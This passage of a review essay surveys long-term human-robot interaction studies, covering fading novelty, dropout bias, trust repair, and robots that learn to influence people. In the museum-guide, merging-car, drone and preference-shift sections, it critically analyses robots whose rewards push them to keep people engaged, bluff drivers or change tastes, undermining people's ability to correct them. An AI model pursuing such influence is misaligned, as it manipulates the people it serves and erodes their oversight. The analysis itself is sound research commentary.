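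There may therefore be a period when people are no longer curious about the robot but haven't yet made a habit of using it. During that period, the robot has to be useful enough for people to keep using it. The tidying robot had roughly reached this point by week 8, when Joan stopped mentioning her glasses.

People who have grown familiar with a robot can also differ in how much they like it. At six months, a 24-year-old woman who knew Karotz well said it had become part of the family and she would miss it. A 22-year-old student who also knew it well said she had seen most of its programs and it was becoming boring, like a toy.

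*A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, published in 2026, followed five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. When the researchers replaced one participant's robot with an identical-looking unit, the count of days since first activation restarted, which confused the participant. The other participants reported no difference between models. One case can't show how common such confusion is, but it suggests that an update or repair can disturb someone's relationship with a robot that has become part of their routine, even if the robot works as well as before.

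### When the robot runs out of things to do

A limited repertoire is one reason interest fades. Coninx and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the quality of interaction dropped quickly when a robot could do too little, and children became bored when it was too repetitive and predictable. As part of the ALIZ-E project, which developed robot companions for children in hospital, they built a system in which Nao, a small humanoid robot, switched between several activities within one session while teaching children with diabetes about their condition.

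Their case study showed that the system could produce varied sessions, but it did not test whether variety keeps children interested for months. Human operators could also control parts of the robot's behaviour, so the variety did not come entirely from the robot.

*A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction* (Kanda, Sato and colleagues, 2007) tested a humanoid robot called Robovie with a mechanism for forming long-term relationships. According to Coninx and colleagues, the robot gradually unlocked new behaviours as children spent more time with it. This overcame the decline seen in the two-week trial, but only among children who regarded the robot as a peer, presumably because the others had less reason to care what it would do next.

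Variety is a doubtful remedy when the robot's job is tidying. The robot could vary what it says to Sam, but Joan would not want it to put her glasses in a different drawer every day. A robot valued for its work needs to do that work dependably, even if this makes it dull.

The results of these studies reflect both the people and the robots available at the time. Robovie and Karotz relied on behaviours prepared in advance. A robot that generates its speech with a large language model can say far more, so children might take longer to get bored with talking to it. It would still have to compete with their other toys, and better conversation wouldn't make its tidying more useful. Language models will probably delay the decline in interest where repetition causes it, but have much less effect where the robot has no useful role. Testing this would require measuring the same people repeatedly over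 months, as in the earlier studies.

### What people expected at the start

The peer condition in Kanda's trial suggests that acceptance depends partly on what someone takes the robot to be. Syrdal (2018), in *The Impact of Social Expectations towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, measured this with a questionnaire that he tried out on 400 visitors to an exhibition in Dublin. Their answers varied mainly along two dimensions: how far they expected to interact with the robot as a social equal, and how much control they expected to have over it. A question about treating the robot like a pet was related to both.

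Syrdal then used the questionnaire in two long-term studies at the University of Hertfordshire. In the first, people met the robots once a week for two months, sometimes in open-ended scenarios and sometimes to complete a set task with them. Their expectations before the first session affected how they evaluated the open-ended sessions throughout the two months and how they worked with the robots on the tasks. In the second study, people came twice a week for six weeks, and their initial expectations again affected their evaluations throughout.

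This matters for sustainability because it suggests that people's initial expectations last beyond the first impression. Two people can spend two months with the same robot, see it do the same things and still judge it differently. Sam might expect a playmate that joins in with the railway, while Petra expects an appliance that obeys her. The robot could then disappoint one of them by behaving as the other wants. In another of Syrdal's experiments, people who expected the robot to be more like an equal preferred it to approach from the front, while those who saw it as a tool preferred a less obtrusive angle.

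In the second study, people's perceptions of the robots after meeting them were more closely related to the social and emotional experience of the sessions, while their initial expectations were related to how they judged the outcomes. Someone could therefore come to enjoy a robot's company and still find that it doesn't do what they wanted it to do.

The design limits how far these results apply to homes. *Views from Within a Narrative* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2014) probably describes the first of the two studies, in which twelve participants visited the university's Robot House once a week for ten weeks. A story connected the visits as episodes in a continuing life with the robots, but nobody had to live with the robots between visits. The sample was also small. With twelve people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so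 only strong effects would show up reliably. The second study makes a chance result less likely, but people who expect a social equal may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

### A museum guide that learned to keep its visitors

Designers can't know in advance what each person expects, so they might let a robot learn from people's reactions. Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022, *Learning on the Job*) did this with Lindsey, a wheeled robot that guides visitors around the archaeology gallery of a museum in Lincoln, England. Visitors choose one of four tours on a touchscreen and can walk away at any time. Over an earlier 103 working days, Lindsey gave more than 2,300 tours, and visitors completed only about 18% of them.

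Before the experiment, Lindsey visited the exhibits in a fixed order and let visitors decide whether they wanted a longer description of each. In the experiment, Lindsey chose the order and decided whether to give the longer description. It learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward over time.

The reward came from a model that estimated visitors' engagement from the robot's camera video about once a second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lindsey averaged these estimates over each action and classed the result as low, medium or high. It then drew the reward at random from the matching third of the scale, which gives average rewards of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

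To choose actions, Lindsey used an algorithm called upper-confidence-bound value iteration. It assigns a value Q to each action a in each situation s at step h of the tour:

Q(s, a) = reward + bonus + expected value of the next situation

The situation includes the tour, the exhibits already visited, the last action and how engaged the visitors were during it. Lindsey estimates the last term by counting how often each situation has followed that action. It works backwards from the final step, then chooses the permitted action with the highest Q. After each tour it adds the new data and recalculates.

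The bonus encourages Lindsey to choose actions it has rarely tried. It equals √(1/N + (H − h)/(20N)), where N is the number of times Lindsey has tried the action in that situation and H − h is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, the bonus is 1.22 after one attempt, 0.61 after four and 0.04 after a thousand. The average difference in reward between low and high engagement is 0.67, so after four attempts the bonus can still nearly offset the reward lost when visitors look bored. After a thousand, it has almost no effect.

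Lindsey started with data from thousands of tours under the old script, then learned for eight weeks from December 2021. Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour than before, and the rate of completed tours rose by over 30%. Del Duchetto and Hanheide then restored the old script for two weeks, and the number of exhibits seen per tour returned to its earlier level. This makes it less likely that visitors had stayed longer just because they had more time after the pandemic closures.

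Yet the model detected lower engagement during the learning weeks than before or after them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have confused the model, but masks would explain the recovery in the last two weeks only if fewer visitors were wearing them by then. Alternatively, the learned tours may have kept bored visitors who would have left early under the old script. Visitors who leave no longer count toward the average, so keeping them would lower average engagement even if nobody was more bored than before.

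The reward might also be responsible. It is always above zero, so every extra action adds to the total, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that this favours longer tours. For example, a visitor who is highly engaged by the introduction and the first exhibit and then leaves produces an average total of 2.5, from three actions at 5/6 each. A visitor who follows Lindsey to all five exhibits and hears the longer description of each, with low engagement throughout, produces a higher total of 2.67, from sixteen actions at 1/6 each.

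Lindsey's policy changed a great deal over these weeks, but its objective stayed the same. A visitor who wants a short tour can leave, but this registers only as lost reward, and the robot learns to keep visitors from leaving. Before the experiment, that visitor could at least decline the longer description. The learned policy replaced this explicit choice with a guess based on the visitor's appearance, which made Lindsey more adaptive and, in this respect, harder to correct.

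Lindsey would also be slow to notice if visitors' preferences changed. Suppose it has tried an action a thousand times in some situation, and visitors then start reacting completely differently. After another hundred attempts, the old reactions still make up 91% of the data behind its estimate, and the small bonus does little to make it investigate. Del Duchetto and Hanheide recognise this problem and suggest a bonus that grows when new results differ from old ones. That would help Lindsey relearn what holds visitors' attention, but not learn that they want to be at the café by noon.

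Most of the visitors probably met Lindsey only once, so the experiment shows a robot changing over months rather than people getting used to one. A poor tour also does them little harm, since they can walk out. The same objective would be more worrying in Joan's living room, where a robot rewarded for every minute of her attention has an incentive to keep talking.

### Why people stop using a robot

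People's reasons for keeping a robot change as they get to know it. De Graaf's group placed 70 of the rabbits in homes for up to six months, including those in the interview study. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) reports people's reasons for refusing or abandoning the robots. It concludes that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, and functionally relevant to keep them. De Graaf's 2015 dissertation, *Living with robots*, found a similar shift. Before people had a robot, their acceptance depended more on *control beliefs*, such as whether they thought they had the skills to use it. With experience, their attitudes toward the robot mattered more.

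The children with a Cozmo mostly stopped using it because they had other toys or lacked the motivation to play with it. In the interview study, de Graaf and colleagues attribute dropout to a gap between what people had expected and what the robot could do. People can therefore stop using a robot that never makes a serious mistake, because it is less interesting than the alternatives or falls short of their hopes. Repeated failures can also drive people away by damaging trust.

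Fischer, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Astro, I'm Home!*, looked for factors that predict acceptance of home robots, starting from a widely used model of technology acceptance. Within that model, the most consistent predictors were how useful people expected the robot to be, how much they expected to enjoy it and the influence of other people. These predictors fit de Graaf's emphasis on usefulness and enjoyment, but they don't show how acceptance changes over months.

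People may accept a robot for longer if it has a definite job. Song, Baba and colleagues (2024) studied a robot in a bakery for six months and found that it had lasting effects on product recommendations to customers. This may be an exception to the usual decline in acceptance, but customers spend only a few minutes in the shop and can buy a recommended product without liking the robot much.

People may also keep using a robot for poor reasons. In *mixed method long term robot usage*, older adults hosted robots at home for between one and twelve months. Guilt affected whether they used the robots, as did the robot's persona, its movement and proactivity, and whether it met their expectations. If someone switches the robot on because she would feel bad about leaving it in the corner, a usage log records acceptance but not whether she has good reason to accept it.

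Equally, a robot that people no longer use has not necessarily failed. In 2025, *The robot that stayed* revisited families who had hosted a reading robot for young children in 2021. It examines how emotional attachment and symbolic meaning helped such robots keep a place in the home after families stopped using them for teaching. A child who has learned to read no longer needs a reading companion, and researchers who counted only hours of use would mistake this for rejection.

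### Why the people who remain look so satisfied

Only 7 of the 21 people in the Karotz interviews were still taking part at six months. De Graaf and colleagues note that the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits once those who rejected it had left. Such dropout can make acceptance appear to rise even if everyone likes the robot less.

Suppose that 7 of the 21 initially rate the robot 8 out of 10 and the other 14 rate it 4, for an average of 5.3. Within two weeks the novelty fades and everyone's rating drops by one point. Individual ratings don't change after that, but the people with low ratings gradually leave, in the numbers that the study recorded. The average is then 4.6 at two weeks, 4.6 at one month, 5.2 at two months and 7.0 at six months. It ends well above where it started, although every person likes the robot less than on the day it arrived.

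*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), by De Graaf's group, reports a similar pattern across the 70 homes. Evaluations dropped at first and later rose among people who had used the robot for longer. The paper relates the rise to the *mere-exposure effect*, in which people come to like something new as it becomes familiar. That may be part of the explanation, but people dropping out could produce the same curve. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the later ratings of people who stayed with those same people's earlier ratings. In the invented example, this would show a fall from 8 to 7.

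Dropout can also distort what people seem to want from a robot. In de Graaf's dissertation, people were more willing to accept a home robot if they expected it to behave less sociably. Yet at six months, most of the remaining Karotz users who talked about the robot's benefits valued its sociability above its usefulness. They may have changed their minds after living with it, or the people who wanted a practical tool may have already left. In the second case, a manufacturer who listened only to the remaining users would make the next model more sociable.

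The reward for taking part may have made this worse. Participants who completed both the questionnaires and the interviews could keep their robot, which is an incentive mainly for people who like it. They also hadn't paid for it, so their reasons for continuing may differ from those of someone who had. Some people may have left the study because they were tired of the interviews, not because they had given up on the robot. If all seven who remained accepted the robot, then anywhere from a third to all of the original 21 did, depending on what the other fourteen thought.

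Cavallo, Esposito and colleagues (2018), in *Robotic Services Acceptance in Smart Environments With Older Adults*, state as background that users abandon one-third of all assistive technologies within a year because they don't accept them. That figure covers many kinds of device and isn't a result of their own study, so it is only a rough comparison. Even an accurate abandonment rate would miss people who can't get rid of the device. Anyone tired of Karotz could unplug it, but Joan lives with a robot that belongs to her daughter, and it will go on tidying around her whether or not she uses it. In the Karotz study, one representative spoke for each household and answered some additional questions about the others' views. If Petra were the representative, the interviews could record the household as satisfied for as long as she kept the robot.

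## What happens when people learn to predict the robot

As people get used to a robot, they learn how it behaves, which matters when the robot chooses actions that depend on people responding in a particular way. An autonomous car that needs a gap might edge into the next lane because drivers usually brake when it does. Its planning software uses a model of the driver to predict her reaction to each possible move, then picks the move with the best predicted result.

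The first few times, the driver brakes because she can't tell whether the autonomous car will give way, and a collision would be far worse for her than a short delay. By the tenth time, she has noticed that it always swings back if she keeps going, so she speeds up to close the gap or passes on the other side. The car's model of her hasn't changed and still predicts that she will brake, so the car repeats a move that no longer works.

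A rough calculation shows how sure she needs to be that the car will give way. Suppose that pushing ahead gains her 5 points if it does and loses her 100 if it doesn't. If the car gives way with probability p, her expected gain from pushing ahead is 5p - 100(1 - p), which is positive only when p is above about 0.95. If she judges the odds correctly, she will eventually push ahead of a car that always gives way, but not of one that gives way nine times in ten. The car loses influence because people can count on it to back down, not simply because it is predictable. Nobody would want a car on the road that never gave way, but it would keep its influence despite being perfectly predictable.

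### Merging cars and a crossing drone

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether real people adapt in this way. A simulated car planned its moves by solving a *Stackelberg game*, a model in which one player moves first and the other chooses the best reply. The car scored better the more it slowed the participant down without a collision, while the participant scored better the further they drove without one.

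Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Online, 45 people watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another 10 drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first. The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The in-person drivers got significantly further in their last encounters in all three settings. They had practised on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't explain the change. But they may have become bolder because a crash in a simulator only loses them points.

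Sagheb and colleagues then tried three ways to make the robot less predictable. *Noise* adds small random errors to its planned movements. *State entropy* rewards it for following paths unlike its earlier ones. *Belief entropy* rewards it for keeping the person unsure what it is trying to do. Entropy measures uncertainty. Someone who thinks the car is equally likely to try to avoid a collision or not has 1 bit of entropy, and someone who is 95% sure it will try has about 0.29 bits. With belief entropy, the robot maximises its usual reward plus a weighted bonus for how uncertain it expects the person to be at the next encounter.

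Belief entropy slowed all five kinds of simulated driver more than the standard controller or noise did. Two of the five kinds were trained on the earlier participants' driving. Noise may help less because a driver can still recognise a manoeuvre when it varies slightly.

In one experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone kept crossing their path. Each person met a standard drone 25 times and a belief-entropy drone 25 times. The standard drone backed off whenever the person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance, so people couldn't learn how close they had to get. The belief-entropy drone spent significantly less time reversing, which was the measure of its influence.

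This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The statistical test counted crossings rather than people, which overstates how much 11 people can show. Reversing time also depends on the drone's settings, since the drone reverses less in its bolder mode even if everyone walks exactly as before. People's growing tendency to push past the standard drone, which unpredictability was supposed to prevent, was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). People gave way to the less predictable drone more often, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether its advantage grows as people become familiar with it.

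### Planning for people to adapt

A robot could instead plan for the way people learn. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) call a robot's behaviour influential if it changes how the person acts and earns the robot more reward. Their framework describes the person with two hidden variables. The first, z, is her current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the set of rules she uses to choose a strategy, such as braking whenever the robot car merges. Her strategy can change during an encounter or between encounters. Her rules change more slowly, for instance when a driver who used to brake starts accelerating instead.

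The robot can see where everyone is and what the person just did, but it has to infer z and φ. It keeps a probability for each possible combination of the two and updates these probabilities after each of her actions. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all remaining encounters, accounting for how that action affects her later strategy and rules. This problem is called a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*. Exact solutions are rarely feasible, so the robot approximates them by simulating possible futures. Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplified versions of this framework that leave out changes in φ, so robots that use them keep expecting the driver to brake.

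Planning further ahead can make a robot more restrained. In one simulation, an artificial driver became aggressive if the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters, and became defensive again after a crash. A car that merges every time soon makes the driver aggressive, but one that has learned these rules could merge in half of the encounters indefinitely. Over 100 encounters, the car using the new framework slowed the artificial drivers more than the standard car did and had fewer collisions.

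Twenty people then drove alongside a standard car, a noisy one and one using the framework, meeting each 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. They learned to get around the first two, but the framework's car kept slowing them down. It also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Participants rated it the hardest to predict and said they had changed their own driving the most. (The 2025 paper also reports the drone experiment again under a different name, so that part is not a second confirmation.)

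In this experiment, participants gained points by getting ahead and the car gained points by slowing them, so the car succeeded by making them do worse. The survey had no questions about whether they trusted the car or would tolerate it. For a driver, learning to pass the car was a kind of correction, because she had found a reliable way to change what it did. A robot that plans around people's adaptation can remove this means of correction. Joan might discover that the tidying robot always stops when she puts her stick forward, and a robot optimised to get down the hallway faster would then have an incentive to make that response less reliable.

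### Trading influence against trust

A car that always backs down isn't a good answer either, since drivers might never let it merge. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, designed a controller to keep some influence over drivers while losing less of their trust. Their φ has a slightly different meaning. It is the driver's belief about the car, which changes slowly and ranges from 0 (she expects it to be assertive) to 1 (she expects it to give way). The fast variable, z, is how she currently weighs progress against safety. A driver who expects the car to give way tends to put progress first.

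The controller tracks 20 guesses about φ, each with its own 50 guesses about z. It gives more weight to the guesses about z that best explain the driver's last few actions. To estimate φ, it combines those actions with more direct evidence, such as the gap between the cars and how fast it is closing. It uses this direct evidence only when the cars are close enough to be negotiating who goes first.

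It then generates 100 possible sequences of actions and gives each a belief cost, where lower is better:

β × influence cost + (1 - β) × trust cost

The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure whether the car will give way, and the trust cost is low when she is sure. The influence cost also has a smaller term that favours an assertive impression, and the trust cost has one that favours an accommodating impression. With the weights that Mun and colleagues used, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.93 at φ = 0.5. At φ = 0.95, they are 0.59 and 0.07. A driver can't be both sure and unsure, so the controller has to trade influence against trust.

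The controller can't sacrifice task performance, for example by accepting a likely crash, to gain more influence. If the predicted penalty for collisions or for failing to merge, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds a threshold, the controller adds a further penalty of a billion, which in effect discards the sequence.

The version that Mun and colleagues recommend switches β between 0 and 1 from one encounter to the next instead of blending the two costs. It optimizes for influence if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and returns to optimizing for trust once neither is true.

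In simulations, drivers made about 22% less progress against a car that always prioritised influence than against one that always prioritised trust. Their progress against the adaptive car was in between. A car that was assertive but predictable had no more influence than the trust-only car, so Mun and colleagues conclude that influence depends on predictability rather than assertiveness. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a period of certainty, so this result is partly built into the simulation.

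Their user study is more informative. Thirty people drove through 20 merges with each version, then rated it on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the median ratings:

| Rating | Trust only | Adaptive | Influence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Feeling tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The adaptive car held people back significantly more than the trust-only car, with no detectable difference from the influence-only car. People also trusted it significantly more than the influence-only car. But their median trust rating for the adaptive car was 3, below the middle of the scale, and it left them as uneasy as the influence-only car did. Most of them would probably not have chosen to share a road with the adaptive car every day.

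Mun and colleagues also installed the adaptive controller on a small electric vehicle. Over ten encounters, it merged in front of a human-driven vehicle while the driver kept yielding. They give no statistics for this test, which shows that the controller runs fast enough on a real vehicle, but not how drivers in general would respond over weeks.

### When influence reaches people's preferences

A driver who brakes for the car still wants to get home quickly, but a robot can also change what someone wants, as the tidying robot may have done when Petra came to dislike the railway. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has a set of reward functions rather than a single fixed one, and the AI system's actions can affect which one describes the person at a given moment. The same evening can therefore get different scores depending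 on which reward function is used.

Suppose that in January Petra would rate an evening with the railway left out at 6 out of 10, and one with a bare rug at 3. If the robot clears the rug and praises the calm for ten evenings, her tastes change, and from then on she rates a bare rug at 9 and the railway at 4. Over 90 evenings, her ratings total 90 × 6 = 540 if the robot leaves the railway out, and 10 × 3 + 80 × 9 = 750 if it clears the rug every evening. A robot that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will therefore change her tastes.

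If her January tastes count throughout, clearing the rug is worth 270 points and leaving the railway 540. If her later tastes count throughout, clearing is worth 810 and leaving 360. Each set of tastes gives more points to the evenings that go with it, so adding up the points can't show which set should count.

The 2025 framework treats Carroll and colleagues' model as a special case in which the hidden variable z is the person's own reward function. Mathematically, a robot can therefore steer Petra's taste in rooms in the same way as a driver's caution, but the effect on the person is very different. A driver who keeps getting held up can notice that she is losing out and look for a way around the car. Once Petra's tastes have changed, her ratings rise and she has no reason to look for an alternative. She could still correct the robot's behaviour but no longer wants to, even though it has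 given her no better reasons to accept it.

### Whether informing people is enough

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that telling people how a social robot might influence them and letting them decide often won't work as a safeguard. Informed consent in medicine and research requires people to understand and absorb the information, not merely receive it. A robot's gaze and movements can set off social reactions even in someone who knows it is a machine, much as people grow attached to film characters they know don't exist. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite, participants knew they could abandon a tedious task whenever they liked, but almost half obeyed when a robot prodded them to continue.

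Berzuk and colleagues propose two aims for designers. *Congruence* means that a robot's appearance matches its abilities, so people form an accurate idea of it. *Human autonomy* means that people can still make their own decisions, especially about whether to deal with the robot at all. Berzuk and colleagues accept that every social robot will mislead people to some extent and that most influence may be harmless. They also compare robot makers to businesses that serve alcohol, which owe their customers some protection because they profit from something that lowers inhibitions. A company whose robot lowers people's guard should have similar duties.

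The belief-entropy drone shows how influence and informed consent can conflict. People could agree to share a room with a drone that varies how close it lets them come, and knowing this would leave them just as uncertain at each crossing. But the most helpful thing to tell them would be that the drone always backs off before touching them, and if they knew that, they could keep walking and it would lose its influence.

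Berzuk and colleagues present a conceptual argument, not new data, and acknowledge that researchers often design persuasion experiments to exaggerate the effect. The driving studies suggest that people can learn to resist some kinds of influence within a dozen encounters, without any explanation, but this may not hold for social influence. A driver who doesn't give in to a car's bluff sees at once that it was a bluff, while someone who has grown fond of a robot may never get a clear sign that her fondness is harming her.

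Consent is hardest to obtain when the person is vulnerable and the robot is meant to change them. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a case study of an autistic boy who spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot. He showed fewer autism-related behaviours than in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. To keep these benefits he might need many more sessions, which would increase the risk of him becoming attached to the robot and preferring it to people. He may not understand what it records, and his parents may feel they have to accept the manufacturer's terms to get him any help. Berzuk and colleagues don't rule out such robots, but they want careful monitoring of how much the child changes, and safeguards suited to that child.

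### Influence that people ask for

Any robot that shares a space with people will influence them, and people often want help with things they find difficult. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots that encouraged healthy behaviour, more than half of them about exercise. Most of the robots coached people by giving instructions, showing them what to do or praising them. In three studies, the robot instead helped people find their own motivation, for example by asking about past successes.

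Suppose Joan asks the robot to remind her to take a walk at three every afternoon. The reminder changes what she does in a way she chose. It doesn't matter that she can predict it, and she may even have her coat on before the robot speaks.

Other techniques in the review are harder to defend. Some robots told people that most others had already taken a drink, and one taunted people during exercise by asking whether they could even manage it. Xu and colleagues suggest that researchers study more negative strategies, as well as the caring remarks that partners use, such as "Your health really matters to me". That sentence might get Joan out of her chair, but it would fail the test of congruence because her health doesn't matter to a robot. Xu and colleagues also warn that persuasion by robots is close to the boundary between support and coercion.

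There is also little evidence that the benefits last. Of the 38 studies in laboratories or field settings, 25 involved a single interaction, so novelty may explain some of their results. The longest study had 119 sessions over three to six months in a rehabilitation centre. The case for beneficial influence therefore rests mostly on the argument that people can want it, which is a good argument when they have asked for it.

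Joan's reminder meets Andriella and colleagues' conditions for ethical influence, but the drone's bluff fails them because it stops working once people know about it. The robot's makers needed to ask Petra early, because in January she could still have said whether she wanted a robot that would make her care more about tidiness.

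## How trust is lost and regained over repeated failures

When Joan complains about her glasses, the robot apologises, but the next day they are in the drawer again. Researchers use the term *trust repair* for such an apology, and for anything else a robot says or does to restore trust after a failure. How good a repair is depends on how trust responds to repeated failures and on whether the robot deserves more trust.

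### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most research on robots treats trust as an attitude, a person's belief that the robot will help her reach her goals when she can't be certain of it and stands to lose if it doesn't. Researchers usually measure it by asking her. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as letting the robot carry a tray instead of carrying it herself. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the robot is at the task in question, *overtrust* exceeds it, and *undertrust* falls short of it. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) want designers to aim for *justified trust*, which requires that the robot's abilities meet people's expectations and that it communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour.

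High trust can lead people to make worse decisions. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), 16 people each handled 60 simulated medicine deliveries in a hospital, either sending a robot on its own or driving it by remote control. Driving always earned 30 points. Sending the robot earned 50 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, and it succeeded three times in four. Sending it was therefore worth 12.5 points on average (0.75 × 50 - 0.25 × 100), and would have been the better choice only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time.

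Using a statistical model of people's choices, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that people in a state of high trust sent the robot on all simple deliveries and 91% of complicated ones, while people in a state of low trust sent it on 51% and 46%. By the game's scoring, people in the low-trust state chose better. The score left out the time and effort of driving, however, so some people may have sent the robot to avoid driving themselves. A higher trust rating, which Mun and colleagues' merging car gave up some influence to get, is therefore not always an improvement.

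People can also trust a robot for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes with clues to a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. It found useful cubes for half of the students, but for the other half it found only one and otherwise failed or led them to irrelevant cubes. Within each half, some students had an attentive dog that followed them, hopped about when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't. The others had a dog that kept its distance and ignored them.

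Each student then solved nine visual puzzles. The dog recommended an answer by standing next to it, and on five puzzles its answer was wrong. Among students whose dog had ignored them, those whose dog searched badly reported much less trust than those whose dog searched well. But students with an attentive dog that searched badly reported about as much trust as those whose dog searched well, and followed its wrong advice about as often. One participant explained, "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time".

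Among students whose robot searched poorly, attentiveness clearly raised reported trust (p < 0.001), but its effect on whether they followed wrong advice was borderline (p = 0.05). Manor and colleagues suggest that attentive gestures could preserve a warehouse worker's trust in a robotic arm that makes occasional errors, which would be useful while the arm is still learning. The same gestures would equally preserve trust in an arm that never improves. In a home, they could also delay corrections, because Joan may complain less about a robot that seems to care.

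### A model that counts successes and failures

To see how trust changes from one event to the next, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model with two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones. The predicted level of trust is

trust = a / (a + b)

and always lies between 0 and 1. (Formally, trust follows a beta distribution, and this is its mean.) Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. For most people the amount for a failure is larger. Suppose a success adds 1, a failure adds 3, and Joan starts with a = 6 and b = 2:

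| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Five successes | 11 | 5 | 0.69 |
| A second failure | 11 | 8 | 0.58 |

Joan's trust would take nine successes to recover from the first failure, so five are not enough. The second failure lowers her trust by 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the first, because she now has more experience of the robot. If she had started with ten times as much experience (a = 60 and b = 20), one failure would only have lowered her trust from 0.75 to 0.72.

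If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at r / (r + 3(1 - r)). Joan's trust in a robot that succeeds nine times in ten settles at 0.75. This needn't be undertrust, because the number isn't her estimate of how often the robot succeeds. If a failure harms her three times as much as a success helps her, it makes sense for failures to count three times as much.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each. The model learned from each person's first ten ratings and then from every tenth one. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Some people's trust swung up and down in ways it couldn't predict, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout.

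The model assumes that the robot's ability never changes, which is a serious limitation for a robot that people are supposed to be able to correct. Suppose a and b have both reached 60 by week 8, so trust is 0.5, and an update then fixes the robot completely. The robot would need 120 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.75. Trust also falls slowly when a good robot breaks, probably more slowly than it would in real people. With a = 180 and b = 20, trust is 0.9, and after ten failures in a row it is still 0.86.

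The order of events doesn't matter in the model, so a failure followed by five successes has the same effect as five successes followed by a failure. But Manor and colleagues cite earlier work in which mistakes at the start of an interaction led to a lasting loss of trust.

The model also assumes that every task has a clear result that the person learns at once. In week 12 the tidying robot put away 58 of 60 objects. At that rate, the model would predict a long-run trust of 58 / (58 + 2 × 3) = 0.91. But the robot logs a pair of glasses in the drawer as a success, while Joan considers it a failure. The robot fails her at that task every day, so her calibrated trust in it for that task is close to zero.

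### Three mistakes, four kinds of repair

The model does not represent what a robot says after a failure. Researchers have mostly studied four verbal repairs: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. These categories overlap because an apology can have several parts. Joan's robot only says that it is sorry, but *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise that the failure won't happen again, and a request for forgiveness.

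*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) compared all four repair strategies using a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes and attempted a repair after each one. After three mistakes and repairs, no strategy had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Robert told the University of Michigan that the result supports the adage in the title and suggests there may be a limit on when trust can fully recover.

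The result doesn't fully support the adage. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that because the robot kept failing, there may not have been enough time to rebuild trust before the next mistake. The experiment therefore shows that the robot's words couldn't rebuild trust as fast as such frequent failures eroded it, but not that people would still distrust a robot that failed three times and then worked well for a month.

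*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a separate experiment with a different result on whether trust repairs become less effective with repetition. In it, 400 people checked boxes that a simulated warehouse robot picked for them. In four groups of 80, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. Each time, it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group. In a fifth group, it made no mistakes. People rated their trust before and after each mistake.

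Before the task, participants had also rated how far they thought the robot could have feelings. Apologies worked better for people who believed it could, and this link was significantly stronger than when the robot stayed silent. Denials showed a similar pattern, but it did not differ reliably from silence, and promises showed no such pattern. Esterwood and Robert report that apologies and denials kept working after repeated mistakes among people who attributed feelings to the robot. They also found no clear statistical evidence that any strategy became less effective from one mistake to the next.

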